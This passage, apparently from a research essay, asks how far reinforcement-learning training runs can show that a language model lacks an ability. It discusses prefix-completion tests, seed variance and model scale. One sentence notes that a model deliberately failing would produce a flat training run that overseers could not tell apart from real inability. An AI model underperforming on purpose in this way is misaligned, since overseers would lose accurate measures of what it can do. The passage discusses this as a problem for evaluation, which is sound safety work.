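Another test is to give the model the first part of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish. Let $H(t)$ be its success rate after seeing $t$ steps. Qu calls the difference $H(t) - H(0)$ the composition gap. A large gap suggests the model can carry out the later steps but can't reach them unaided. The test requires at least one correct solution, and the gap is meaningless if the steps shown give away the answer.

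Repeating a run can also change the conclusion. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on their earliest saved models worked with some random seeds and failed with others. Two runs from the same starting point had nearly identical training rewards, but only one improved substantially on GSM8K. DELTA reports a long flat stretch before a sudden rise, so stopping a run early can also lead to the wrong conclusion. A model that deliberately failed would also produce a flat run, because the overseer would see only failures.

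Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Qu's models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and those in the unlearnability study have at most 3 billion. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion, and *KARL* used a larger open model but counted only 16 attempts. Larger models may already have more of the component skills. If so, a training run with no improvement would be even weaker evidence that an ability is missing.

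Size alone may not make reinforcement learning more effective, though. When Bansal and colleagues increased their model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, the larger model started with higher accuracy on MATH but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.
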